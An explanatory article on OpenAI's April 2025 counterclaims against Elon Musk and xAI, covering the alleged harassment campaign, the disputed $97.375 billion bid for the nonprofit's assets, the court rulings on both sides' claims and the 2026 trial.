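# OpenAI's April 2025 counterclaims against Elon Musk: the harassment and sham bid accusations

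## What were Musk and OpenAI fighting over when OpenAI countersued?

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, filed two counterclaims against Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing it. A counterclaim is a claim that a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same case. OpenAI accused Musk and his AI company, xAI, of a years-long campaign of harassment, most recently including a sham bid of $97.375 billion for the assets of the charity that controlled OpenAI. Musk had brought the case, *Musk v. Altman* (Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive), in federal court in Oakland, California, to stop what he saw as an attempt to turn that charity to private gain.

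### A charity with a company underneath it

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The founders wanted everyone to benefit. Under its certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit did not exist for "the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. Musk (2024) quoted the second phrase against it in *Complaint*. Musk co-chaired the board until he left in February 2018 after a quarrel over who would control a planned for-profit arm.

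OpenAI's work turned out to need more computing power than donations could pay for. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a hybrid it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling agreed in advance, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. One of those investors who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and board members who held a stake could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

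*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, traces how the nonprofit's control worked on paper. The nonprofit owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner with the power to run OpenAI LP. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake and whose operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's control of the whole business and its claim on profits above the caps were both valuable. The scholars warned that all of this depended on directors who took their duty to the charity seriously.

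### What the restructuring would have changed

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed replacing this arrangement. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

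OpenAI wanted to simplify its structure because it needed more capital than it had ever imagined, and investors on that scale wanted conventional equity. According to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims, some investors in recent funding rounds had insisted on the right to drop certain commitments, or to take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to make the change. The Reuters reporter Tong noted in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that a $40 billion round depended on finishing it by the end of 2025.

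Musk called the plan a conversion of a charity into a business. OpenAI rejected the word "conversion" because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be one of the best-funded in history. OpenAI was right about the legal form, but its objection did not address control of the business, which the nonprofit would have lost while keeping its wealth. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that OpenAI later dropped that part of the plan after pressure from the attorneys general.

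Musk was not the only one to object. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from lawyers, AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, argued that attorneys general can enforce the duty a nonprofit's directors owe to the public, whereas only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they balance profit against a public benefit. Shareholders, it argued, have a strong incentive to favor profit.

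The swap also required someone to value what the nonprofit was giving up. Charitable assets must stay in charitable use, so the nonprofit needed full value in return. If the valuation was too low, the nonprofit would receive too few shares and the investors would gain the difference. OpenAI promised a fair valuation by independent financial advisers, but there was no market price to start from. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that a for-profit OpenAI should pay at least $30 billion for control, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The precedent was the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after it moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. An outside offer for the nonprofit's assets, such as the one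 Musk's group made in February 2025, would put a public dollar figure on them while the board was still deliberating.

Two state attorneys general had a say in the change. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had a role because the nonprofit was incorporated in her state, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". She opened a review on 9 October 2024. Rob Bonta of California had a role because OpenAI has its headquarters there and his office protects assets held in charitable trust. On 6 December 2024, one of his deputies wrote to ask OpenAI how it meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. The Markup also relayed a report that Meta, another OpenAI competitor, wrote to Bonta six days later and urged him to stop the change.

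### Musk's lawsuits

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, ten months before OpenAI published its plan. He filed in state court in San Francisco against Altman, Brockman and a group of OpenAI companies, on five counts, the first of which was breach of contract. He said the contract was a "Founding Agreement" the three men had made in 2015, under which the new lab would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit and would share its technology openly unless safety weighed against doing so. OpenAI said Musk had assembled this agreement from the certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange and a blog post.

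Musk dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and kept the design secret. He alleged that the secrecy was commercially motivated and benefited Microsoft. He also alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

OpenAI responded with a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to throw out a claim because the law would give no remedy even if the factual allegations were true. The hearing was set for 10 a.m. on 12 June 2024. Late the previous morning, Musk's lawyers told OpenAI that he was withdrawing the suit. OpenAI complained that they gave no explanation.

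Musk sued again on 5 August, this time in federal court and with new lawyers. The new complaint shifted the emphasis from a broken agreement to deceit. It alleged that Altman and Brockman had "intentionally courted and deceived" him into backing the nonprofit and had then drained it of its technology and assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024).

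Musk amended his complaint on 14 November, bringing 26 counts that ranged from fraud to antitrust violations and racketeering. His new fellow plaintiffs were xAI, which he had founded in March 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and an associate of his. The new defendants included Microsoft and Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk also named Bonta as a defendant, because one count required the attorney general's presence and Bonta had not agreed to join as a plaintiff.

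The 26 counts rested on a fairly simple grievance. Musk and Zilis (2024) argued in *Verified First Amended Complaint* that Musk had given OpenAI his name, his time, tens of millions of dollars and his help in recruiting scientists because he was assured that a nonprofit would put safety and openness ahead of anyone's enrichment. They alleged that Altman and Brockman, working with Microsoft, had then built a web of for-profit companies whose only value came from the charity's intellectual property, staff and good name. Investors now valued the result at $157 billion. Musk had an obvious interest in slowing OpenAI down because he owned a competitor, but he could still have been misled as a donor.

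### The ruling of 4 March 2025

On 29 November 2024 the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids certain conduct until the trial. OpenAI called the motion "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", as quoted in Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*, and later accused Musk of harassment in its counterclaims. To win a preliminary injunction, a party must ordinarily show that it will probably succeed at trial, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the plaintiffs had not met that burden on any of their four requests.

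The first request was to ban any agreement that kept investors from funding OpenAI's competitors. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could not ask for this himself because the alleged injury was xAI's. xAI relied mainly on three newspaper articles and offered no sworn statement from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had only told certain investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. The judge also saw no irreparable harm, since xAI had raised more than $11 billion.

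The judge rejected two more requests for lack of standing, the right to bring a claim. The plaintiffs wanted to bar overlaps between the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI, but Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in March 2023, and a Microsoft employee had stopped attending its meetings as an observer in July 2024, months before the plaintiffs raised the claim. They also wanted to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which any defendant had a material financial interest. California's self-dealing statute gives the right to sue over this to a charity's current members, directors and officers, and to relators, people authorised by the attorney general. Musk and Zilis were none of these. Their application to become relators was still pending when she ruled, and Bonta's office refused it on 14 April, as OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office wrote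 in a letter, which Tong reported, that Musk had not adequately shown that his action would benefit the public.

That left Musk's central request, an order to halt the restructuring. It depended on whether his donations had created a contract or a charitable trust, meaning a gift that the recipient must use for a stated charitable purpose. The terms of the donations mattered more than their size, and sources differ on the size. Gonzalez Rogers treated "$44+ million" as undisputed. OpenAI's counterclaims referred to approximately $40 million that Musk "claims" to have given. OpenAI's December 2024 announcement put all cash donations at $137 million, with less than a third from Musk, or under $46 million.

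No gift document set conditions on Musk's donations, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman had sent him a plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop paying unless the others committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman wrote back that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's contention that there was no evidence of donations solicited on those terms. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. On the papers alone, the judge called the question "a toss-up", and she refused the injunction because Musk had not shown that he was likely to succeed.

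The rest of her analysis was friendlier to Musk. If a trust did exist, she wrote, the balance of hardships and the public interest would favour him, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would be an irreparable harm. She added in a footnote that Musk's own offer for the assets undermined his claim of such harm, though she did not need to rely on that point. She also refused to dismiss the trust claim for lack of standing, because the modern trend in the law is to let the person who set up a charitable trust sue to enforce it. In the same order, she dismissed the counts on overlapping boards and self-dealing.

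The charitable trust claim was too close, and the public interest in resolving it too great, for it to wait behind two dozen others. Gonzalez Rogers thought the full case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, long after OpenAI's deadline for the restructuring. She therefore offered a trial in the autumn of 2025 on that claim, and perhaps on the related contract claims, if the rest of the case was paused until then. Her offer led to the later division between first-phase claims, which the court would try early, and deferred claims. By mid-April 2025, a jury trial was scheduled for the spring of 2026.

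OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 9 April 2025, five weeks after the ruling, in the same document as its answer to the charitable trust claim. Musk had brought part of his case on behalf of OpenAI, Inc., as a former member defending the charity against its managers. OpenAI, Inc. now sued him alongside two for-profit companies, OpenAI OpCo, LLC (called OpenAI LP in 2019) and OpenAI Global, LLC (formed in December 2022). The three sued Musk and xAI, but not Zilis. Their first counterclaim alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Their second alleges tortious interference, the wrongful disruption of another party's business relationships.

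## What did OpenAI accuse Musk of, and how strong is the evidence that the bid was a sham?

In its counterclaims, OpenAI described two years of attacks by Musk but asked the court to hold him and xAI liable for only one of them, the February 2025 bid. It cited the others to explain why he had made the bid and might do something similar again.

### The alleged campaign

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 but did not announce it until 12 July. Days after incorporating it, he backed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing any AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI alleged that a moratorium would have stalled it while Musk caught up. Thousands of people signed the letter, many of them academics with no company to protect, so Musk's support for it proves little about his motive. His silence about xAI at the time looks worse.

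A few weeks after the moratorium call, according to OpenAI, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential company documents. The lawyer said Musk, as a former donor and director, wanted to be sure Microsoft was not taking advantage of OpenAI. When OpenAI asked for the customary limits on how Musk could use the documents, the lawyer allegedly warned that it would "regret this conversation". Two weeks after Musk got access, he disparaged OpenAI on television.

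In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. On the day he and the company agreed on his return, Musk posted a link on X to a letter supposedly written by disgruntled employees and said its concerns seemed worth investigating. OpenAI called the letter a widely recognised hoax. In later posts Musk called OpenAI "evil" and "a total scam". OpenAI also counted his state lawsuit, which he dropped the day before a hearing, as harassment, along with his letters asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make the nonprofit auction its assets. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a data-centre venture. Musk publicly questioned its viability and, OpenAI alleged, privately urged investors to stay away.

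The posts and court filings are public, but OpenAI offered only its own account of the lawyer's threat and the private warnings to investors. Much of the conduct would also fit a donor who sincerely believed he had been cheated, since he might well demand records, write to regulators and sue. OpenAI responded that Musk's own AI company, xAI, stood to gain from every setback to OpenAI.

Neither counterclaim is for harassment as such. The alleged pattern of harassment matters mainly to the injunction OpenAI wanted, because a court needs some reason to think a defendant will repeat the conduct. A single offer that the board had already turned down would be a weak reason, so OpenAI called the bid "only the latest episode" in a campaign that Musk was likely to continue.

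### The unfair competition claim

OpenAI accused Musk and xAI of unfair and fraudulent practices under the UCL, but not of unlawful ones. It alleged that they unfairly used the bid to hamper a rival's fundraising and so strengthen xAI's position. OpenAI called this an "incipient" antitrust violation (conduct that threatens to become a violation), or at least a breach of the spirit of the antitrust laws. It also alleged that the bid was fraudulent because it led the public to think that Musk's group wanted to buy the nonprofit's assets when it really wanted to disrupt OpenAI.

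A private party can sue under the UCL only if it has lost money or property. OpenAI cited the cost of advisers and employees' time but gave no figure. Its board met to discuss the letter, commissioned legal and financial analyses, and took briefings from senior staff. That response seems slightly inconsistent with OpenAI's claim that it recognised the bid as a feint, but the directors of a charity could hardly ignore a written offer of nearly $100 billion.

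OpenAI asked for restitution, interest and an injunction. The injunction was more promising than restitution, which ordinarily returns what the defendant took from the plaintiff, because OpenAI had paid its own advisers and staff, not Musk.

### The interference claim

The other claim is tortious interference with prospective economic advantage. OpenAI had to show that it had relationships likely to bring it future benefits, that Musk and xAI knew of them and intentionally acted to disrupt them, and that they succeeded and caused a loss. OpenAI named its relationships with investors, employees and customers.

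OpenAI said the most about the bid's effect on its dealings with investors. It was raising money when the letter arrived, and it alleged that Musk knew this. It said the bid had made those dealings "more costly and burdensome" and might raise its cost of capital, but it identified no investor who had withdrawn or demanded better terms.

On employees, OpenAI noted that Musk had dismissed more than 6,000 people, about 80% of the workforce, within six months of buying Twitter. It also cited a study of AI companies' risk management in which xAI scored 0 out of 5, which might worry staff who had joined OpenAI for its mission. OpenAI again named no employee who had left and no customer who had cancelled. It alleged the harm to both groups "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but can't confirm from its own knowledge.

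Interference must also be "independently wrongful", meaning it must break some legal rule apart from the interference itself. Without that requirement, a company could sue a rival merely for winning over its customers. OpenAI argued that the bid was independently wrongful because it was an unfair and fraudulent business practice under the UCL. As pleaded, the interference claim therefore depended on the UCL violation, although the UCL claim could succeed alone. OpenAI could recover damages, including punitive damages, only through the interference claim.

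### The offer and its rejection

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent OpenAI's board a four-page letter of intent on 10 February 2025. *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI bid* (Mathews, 2025) describes its terms. Musk's group expected to pay the whole $97.375 billion in cash, and the purchase would not be conditional on third-party borrowing. The group wanted access to OpenAI's books, facilities and staff before closing, and the final price would depend on negotiation. The offer would run until 10 May unless, before then, the board agreed to a sale or declined in writing, or both sides withdrew.

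The letter, which Musk signed, named xAI and six investment firms as backers: Valor Management, Baron Capital Group, Vy Fund III, Atreides Management, Eight Partners VC and Emanuel Capital Management. The group promised to make OpenAI a "safety-focused, open-source force for good" again in a statement that Toberoff distributed, quoted in Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025). OpenAI complained that the letter itself did not mention the mission.

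Altman answered the same day with a post on X offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's bid. He then told CNBC that Musk was probably trying to "slow down a competitor" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition", according to *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025).

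### OpenAI's evidence of a sham

OpenAI's most substantial point was that the letter included no proof that anyone had the $97.375 billion. The group said it had based the price partly on financial projections, but OpenAI had never published any or given them to the investors. The investors also hadn't examined the business, but that is weak evidence of a sham, since buyers commonly send a letter of intent before inspecting the books, and this letter asked for an inspection. The missing proof of funds is harder to excuse in an offer of this size, though the letter was only an opening step.

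OpenAI also described the backers as close associates of Musk, some with large stakes in his other companies. They may have lent their names as a favour, or Musk may equally have turned to people who had already trusted him with large sums.

One of them, the fund manager Ron Baron, gave OpenAI its most vivid evidence. In OpenAI's account of a CNBC interview, Baron admitted that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed only $5 million. As a share of the price, that is

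$5,000,000 ÷ $97,375,000,000 = 0.0000513, or about 0.00513%.

The group would have needed 19,475 commitments of that size. Baron's sum shows that one named investor had almost none of his own money at stake, but it does not show that the group lacked the money, since other backers may have promised far more. His explanation of the bid's purpose was more damaging. According to OpenAI, he suggested that the point was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI, not to buy it. That directly supports the sham theory, although Baron admitted that he had not followed the matter closely.

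The alleged joke in the price is the weakest evidence. OpenAI claimed that the price referred to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*, and cited a Guardian opinion column. The reference is possible, since Musk has named SpaceX equipment after ships in Banks's books, but the figure in the letter was $97.375 billion, which gives the digits 974 only when rounded. Even a deliberate joke would not prove the bid was a sham, because Musk's 2022 offer of $54.20 a share for Twitter was widely read as a cannabis joke and he ended up paying it.

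OpenAI also alleged that Toberoff gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before the board received it. Hostile bidders often go public because shareholders can sell to them without the directors' approval, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. The likely audiences for a public bid were the attorneys general, OpenAI's investors and the press, who could put pressure on the board but could not sell the bidders anything.

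### How the bid could raise the price of the restructuring

That pressure was partly financial, because the number of shares the nonprofit would receive in the restructuring depended on how its existing interest was valued. OpenAI was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $340 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025).

If the new company were worth $340 billion and the advisers valued the nonprofit's interest at $30 billion, the minimum Weissman had suggested for control, the nonprofit would receive about 9% of the shares (30 ÷ 340). At the price in Musk's letter, it would receive about 29% (97.375 ÷ 340). The additional $67 billion or so in shares would come out of what was left for investors and employees. The bid was an even larger share, 62%, of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in late 2024.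 *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan* also makes this comparison.

The board did not have to adopt Musk's price, but if it had accepted a much lower one, it would have had to explain to two attorneys general why the charity should take less than a buyer had offered in writing. Toberoff made this harder by announcing that the group would match or exceed any higher bid. OpenAI called this an artificial attempt to raise the price floor by people who had no part in the valuation and no inside information.

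OpenAI, Inc. was an odd party to this complaint, because it was the charity whose assets were being priced, and a higher price would have made it richer. OpenAI's best answer is that a charity gains nothing from a price nobody intends to pay, and loses if that price deters investors in a business it partly owns. Whether Musk's figure was useful evidence of the assets' value therefore depended on whether his group meant to pay it.

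### Musk's reply

Musk's lawyers told the court on 12 February 2025 that the offer was serious, but that he would withdraw it if the board halted the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. Otherwise, they argued, the charity must receive what a buyer with no ties to it would pay, according to a Reuters story on Zawya. In Dubai the next day, Musk accused OpenAI of trying to "completely delete the nonprofit", eWeek reported. That was an exaggeration, since the nonprofit would have survived.

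The argument about price is a good one, because Altman ran the company that would benefit from a low valuation and sat on the board of the charity that needed a high one. OpenAI had promised independent advisers, but an outside offer is a useful check on advisers the seller has chosen. When OpenAI filed its counterclaims, Toberoff replied by email that the board had never "genuinely considered the bid", according to an Associated Press story on Value the Markets. The board's four days of meetings and commissioned analyses weaken that claim, though Altman's public refusal on the first day, before any of that work, supports it.

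The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2025) thought the offer to withdraw revealed the bid's real purpose: "So it's pretty clear what the intention is here." But someone who does not want a charity sold, and wants it to get a full price if it is, could reasonably make the same offer. The condition shows that Musk would have accepted an outcome other than buying OpenAI, but not that he would have refused to buy it.

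OpenAI also argued that the bid contradicted Musk's lawsuit, since he was asking a judge to keep charitable assets out of private hands while bidding for them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had noted the tension in her March 2025 ruling, and OpenAI raised it again at the trial of Musk's claims in spring 2026. Under cross-examination, Musk agreed that xAI was a for-profit business and had not open-sourced its most current models, The Mendocino Voice reported. Taylor testified that an offer from for-profit investors "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

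This weakens Musk's claim to be defending the charity, but it does not help OpenAI prove that the bid was a sham. If Musk wanted OpenAI's technology for his own company, he had good reason to make a serious offer.

### What emerged after the counterclaims

In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that Musk had said in sworn answers that he approached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, about financing the bid. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025) reported that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter or took part. In text messages that later became public, Musk asked Zuckerberg on 3 February 2025 whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", Fortune (2026) reported.

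Musk's message to Zuckerberg is among the better evidence that the bid was real. He sent it privately to one of the few people who could have supplied much of the money. It also complicates OpenAI's chronology, because it shows Musk recruiting bidders the day before the injunction hearing of 4 February. The counterclaims said he turned to the bid after that hearing, before the judge could rule. But if Zuckerberg refused, the group would still have been looking for money a week before it named its price.

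Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, gave the fullest account of the bid's purpose at the trial on 30 April 2026. He testified that Altman was "on both sides of the table" and was trying to discount the nonprofit's assets. He said the group bid to create a market price that California's attorney general would have to consider. After OpenAI's lawyers objected, Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury out and questioned Birchall herself, according to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*.

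Birchall told the judge that he had phoned the prospective investors, who had long-standing ties to Musk, and given them only the total figure. Lawyers then took over. He said he got the price from the legal team, not Musk, but did not remember who had chosen it and could not recall anyone except Toberoff doing any analysis behind it. He also did not remember discussing the bid with Musk at all, though he insisted that it was strictly a business deal. The judge told him he was "not very convincing today" and said she was struggling to see how he could help raise such a sum and recall so little.

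*Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck* (Swift, 2026) reports that the next day the judge said she would strike Birchall's testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it. The jury could not rely on it, and limits on discovery had kept OpenAI from investigating further. The testimony is still informative to readers outside the courtroom, but it gives some support to each side. A price from a litigation lawyer, with no other analysis that Birchall could recall, makes the bid look like a legal tactic. But he also said the bid was meant to make the charity's assets more expensive, as Musk's side had said since February 2025.

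### Could the bid be both serious and disruptive?

Musk stood to gain from almost any response. If the board accepted, he would get OpenAI. If it abandoned the restructuring, he would get what he was suing for. If it refused the offer and continued restructuring, his price would complicate the valuation, and OpenAI would have to spend time and money dealing with it. His offer could therefore have been sincere even if he also welcomed the damage it did.

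The publicity, the offer to withdraw, Baron's remarks and Birchall's testimony are good evidence that Musk's group wanted to affect the restructuring. The evidence that the group would not have paid is weaker, and consists mostly of things the letter lacked. Because the board refused quickly, the group never had to produce the money.

Mixed motives would make OpenAI's claims harder to win. The fraud theory would be much weaker, because a group that was willing to buy did not deceive the public about wanting to. The unfairness theory might survive, since it depends on harm to competition and an intent to weaken a rival. But that theory also alleges a sham bid, and OpenAI would have difficulty persuading a court that a competitor acts unfairly by offering a charity a high price it is prepared to pay.

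## How did Musk defend himself in court, and what did the judges decide?

Musk first argued that the law protected his conduct, whatever his motives. In early May 2025 his lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims or delay them until later in the case. She refused to dismiss them, but the trial that began in April 2026 covered only Musk's own claims.

### Did the law protect the bid?

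In Musk's motion, his lawyers called his communications with government officials and opposing counsel "lawful, justified, and protected" under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine and California's litigation privilege, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025).

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two US Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, shields people from liability for petitioning the government, usually regardless of their motive. In the Noerr case, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt competing truckers, and the Court held that antitrust law did not forbid it. Courts have since extended the doctrine to lawsuits and to many claims outside antitrust law. The main exception is for shams, in which someone uses a government process to harm a rival without caring about the result. For example, a company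 might file a baseless lawsuit just to make a competitor pay for lawyers.

Musk's letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware fit the doctrine well, since he was asking public officials to make the nonprofit auction its assets. But OpenAI was suing over the bid, which his group had addressed to a private board, and not over those letters. For the doctrine to cover the bid, Musk had to treat it as part of his appeal to the attorneys general, who were then examining the restructuring. Birchall later testified that the group wanted to set a price California's attorney general would have to consider, which gives that reading some support. The reading is still strained, because the letter of intent was a request for OpenAI's board to sell something, not a request for government action.

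California's litigation privilege protects statements made in connection with a lawsuit, even false or malicious ones, so that parties and their lawyers can speak freely without being sued for what they say. The statement must be logically related to the case and help achieve its aims, and the privilege generally does not cover statements to the press. The motion's reference to opposing counsel was presumably meant to bring the letter of intent under the privilege, since Toberoff, who delivered it, also represented Musk in the lawsuit.

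This argument was awkward for Musk because tying the bid more closely to his lawsuit strengthened his claim to the privilege but also made the bid look more like a legal tactic. OpenAI had cited Baron's remark about discovery to show that Musk was using the bid to gain an advantage in the lawsuit. But it didn't want to concede that the bid was a communication in the lawsuit, which would have helped Musk claim the privilege.

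According to *Musk: UCL Counterclaims By OpenAI Target Protected Speech* (Mealey's, 2025), Musk also called the logic of OpenAI's fraud theory "circular" and said the theory did not meet the required pleading standard. Federal rules require a party alleging fraud to give particulars, such as who deceived whom, when and how. OpenAI's theory was that the bid misled the public about Musk's wish to buy the assets, which assumes he had no such wish, and calling the bid a sham could not prove that. But the objection was overstated, because OpenAI had alleged separate facts, including the missing proof of funds and Baron's interview.

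A more serious problem for OpenAI is that it claimed to have seen through the bid. Federal courts in California have often required a party suing over fraud under the UCL to have itself relied on the deception, and OpenAI alleged only that Musk's group had misled other people.

OpenAI answered on 28 May that Musk's motion had "no grounding in facts", according to Reuters' *OpenAI argues to keep countersuit against Musk in trial over for-profit shift* (2025). It described the bid as an attempt to create a media frenzy. That description helped OpenAI counter the litigation privilege, because a press campaign is much less closely tied to court proceedings than a letter between lawyers. OpenAI also opposed any delay and asked the judge to include the counterclaims in the early trial.

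### The ruling of 12 August 2025

Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's motion to dismiss, finding the counterclaims "sufficient" to proceed (The Hill, *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*). Both the unfair competition (UCL) claim and the interference claim survived (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). The UCL claim mattered more because the interference claim depended on it.

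The judge held that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's promotion of the bid in the media because it was too far removed from advocacy in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). This distinction was sensible because Musk did not need to tell newspaper readers about the bid to argue his case to a judge, and OpenAI's board could have considered the bid just as well in private.

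The distinction could still limit what OpenAI recovers. Some of its alleged losses, such as unease among investors, plausibly came from the publicity. Others, such as the cost of advisers, came at least partly from the letter, which the board would have had to review even without the publicity. If only the publicity falls outside the privilege, Musk could argue that he owes nothing for the cost of reviewing the letter.

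Much of the press coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Musk must face claims that he had tried to harm OpenAI through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and the sham bid. OpenAI had alleged all of that, but it had sued only over the bid. The judge's denial of Musk's motion to dismiss only allowed OpenAI to try to prove its case. The judge did not find that any of the allegations were true, since a motion to dismiss does not test the facts.

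Musk also lost some of his own claims that day. He had filed a second amended complaint on 22 May, after OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. The judge dismissed the claims he had rewritten and did not allow him to amend them again, according to an excerpt of the order in The American Bazaar. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) counted three such claims. They included his racketeering claim and a claim that OpenAI had breached the implied covenant of good faith, the unwritten promise that neither side will deprive the other of a contract's benefits.

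Musk brought the racketeering claim under a federal law that is aimed mainly at organised crime but also lets private parties sue. He had to show that the defendants ran an enterprise through a pattern of crimes. He pointed to what the founders had told him in 2015 and 2017. Gonzalez Rogers had already found those communications insufficient, and Musk did not explain in the new complaint how they amounted to a pattern of racketeering, according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025).

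### Why OpenAI could not investigate the bid

Gonzalez Rogers upheld the counterclaims in August, but the early trial did not include them. She had begun dividing up the case on 1 May, when her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) paused some of Musk's claims and selected others for what she called Phase I. After the August ruling, PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* reported that both sides' claims were moving forward, with a jury trial scheduled for 16 March 2026. The trial began six weeks later than scheduled.

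OpenAI sought more information about the bid through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. Its request covered any role played by Meta and Zuckerberg, whom Musk had approached about financing the bid. In late August, a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes before trial, blocked the request and ruled that this discovery must wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

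The delay hurt OpenAI because the strongest evidence for or against a sham would be whatever the backers had promised in private, and OpenAI was unlikely to see those promises without discovery. The delay also had a downside for Musk's side, since records of firm financing would have been the best answer to the accusation.

Musk did better with his own requests. In September, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce key planning documents about its restructuring. OpenAI had objected that the information could influence a future takeover bid by Musk or future investments by Microsoft. Musk therefore won access to the plans of a company he had offered to buy seven months earlier, while OpenAI still could not investigate that offer. The results differed because the documents bore directly on the restructuring Musk was challenging, whereas the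 bid mattered mainly to OpenAI's counterclaims.

### The trial of Musk's claims

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for judgment in their favour without a trial, arguing that OpenAI had never promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit and that his donations came without conditions. Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that OpenAI responded by calling the lawsuit part of Musk's "ongoing pattern of harassment" and said it looked forward to demonstrating this at trial. But the jury would not be asked to rule on the counterclaims, so OpenAI could use the harassment accusation only to cast doubt on Musk's case.

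Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else).

The judge split the trial into two parts, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* describes. A jury would hear evidence on liability and give her an advisory verdict, which she could reject, and she would then decide on remedies herself if necessary. This split was separate from her earlier division between first-phase and deferred claims, and a remedies hearing would not have included the counterclaims.

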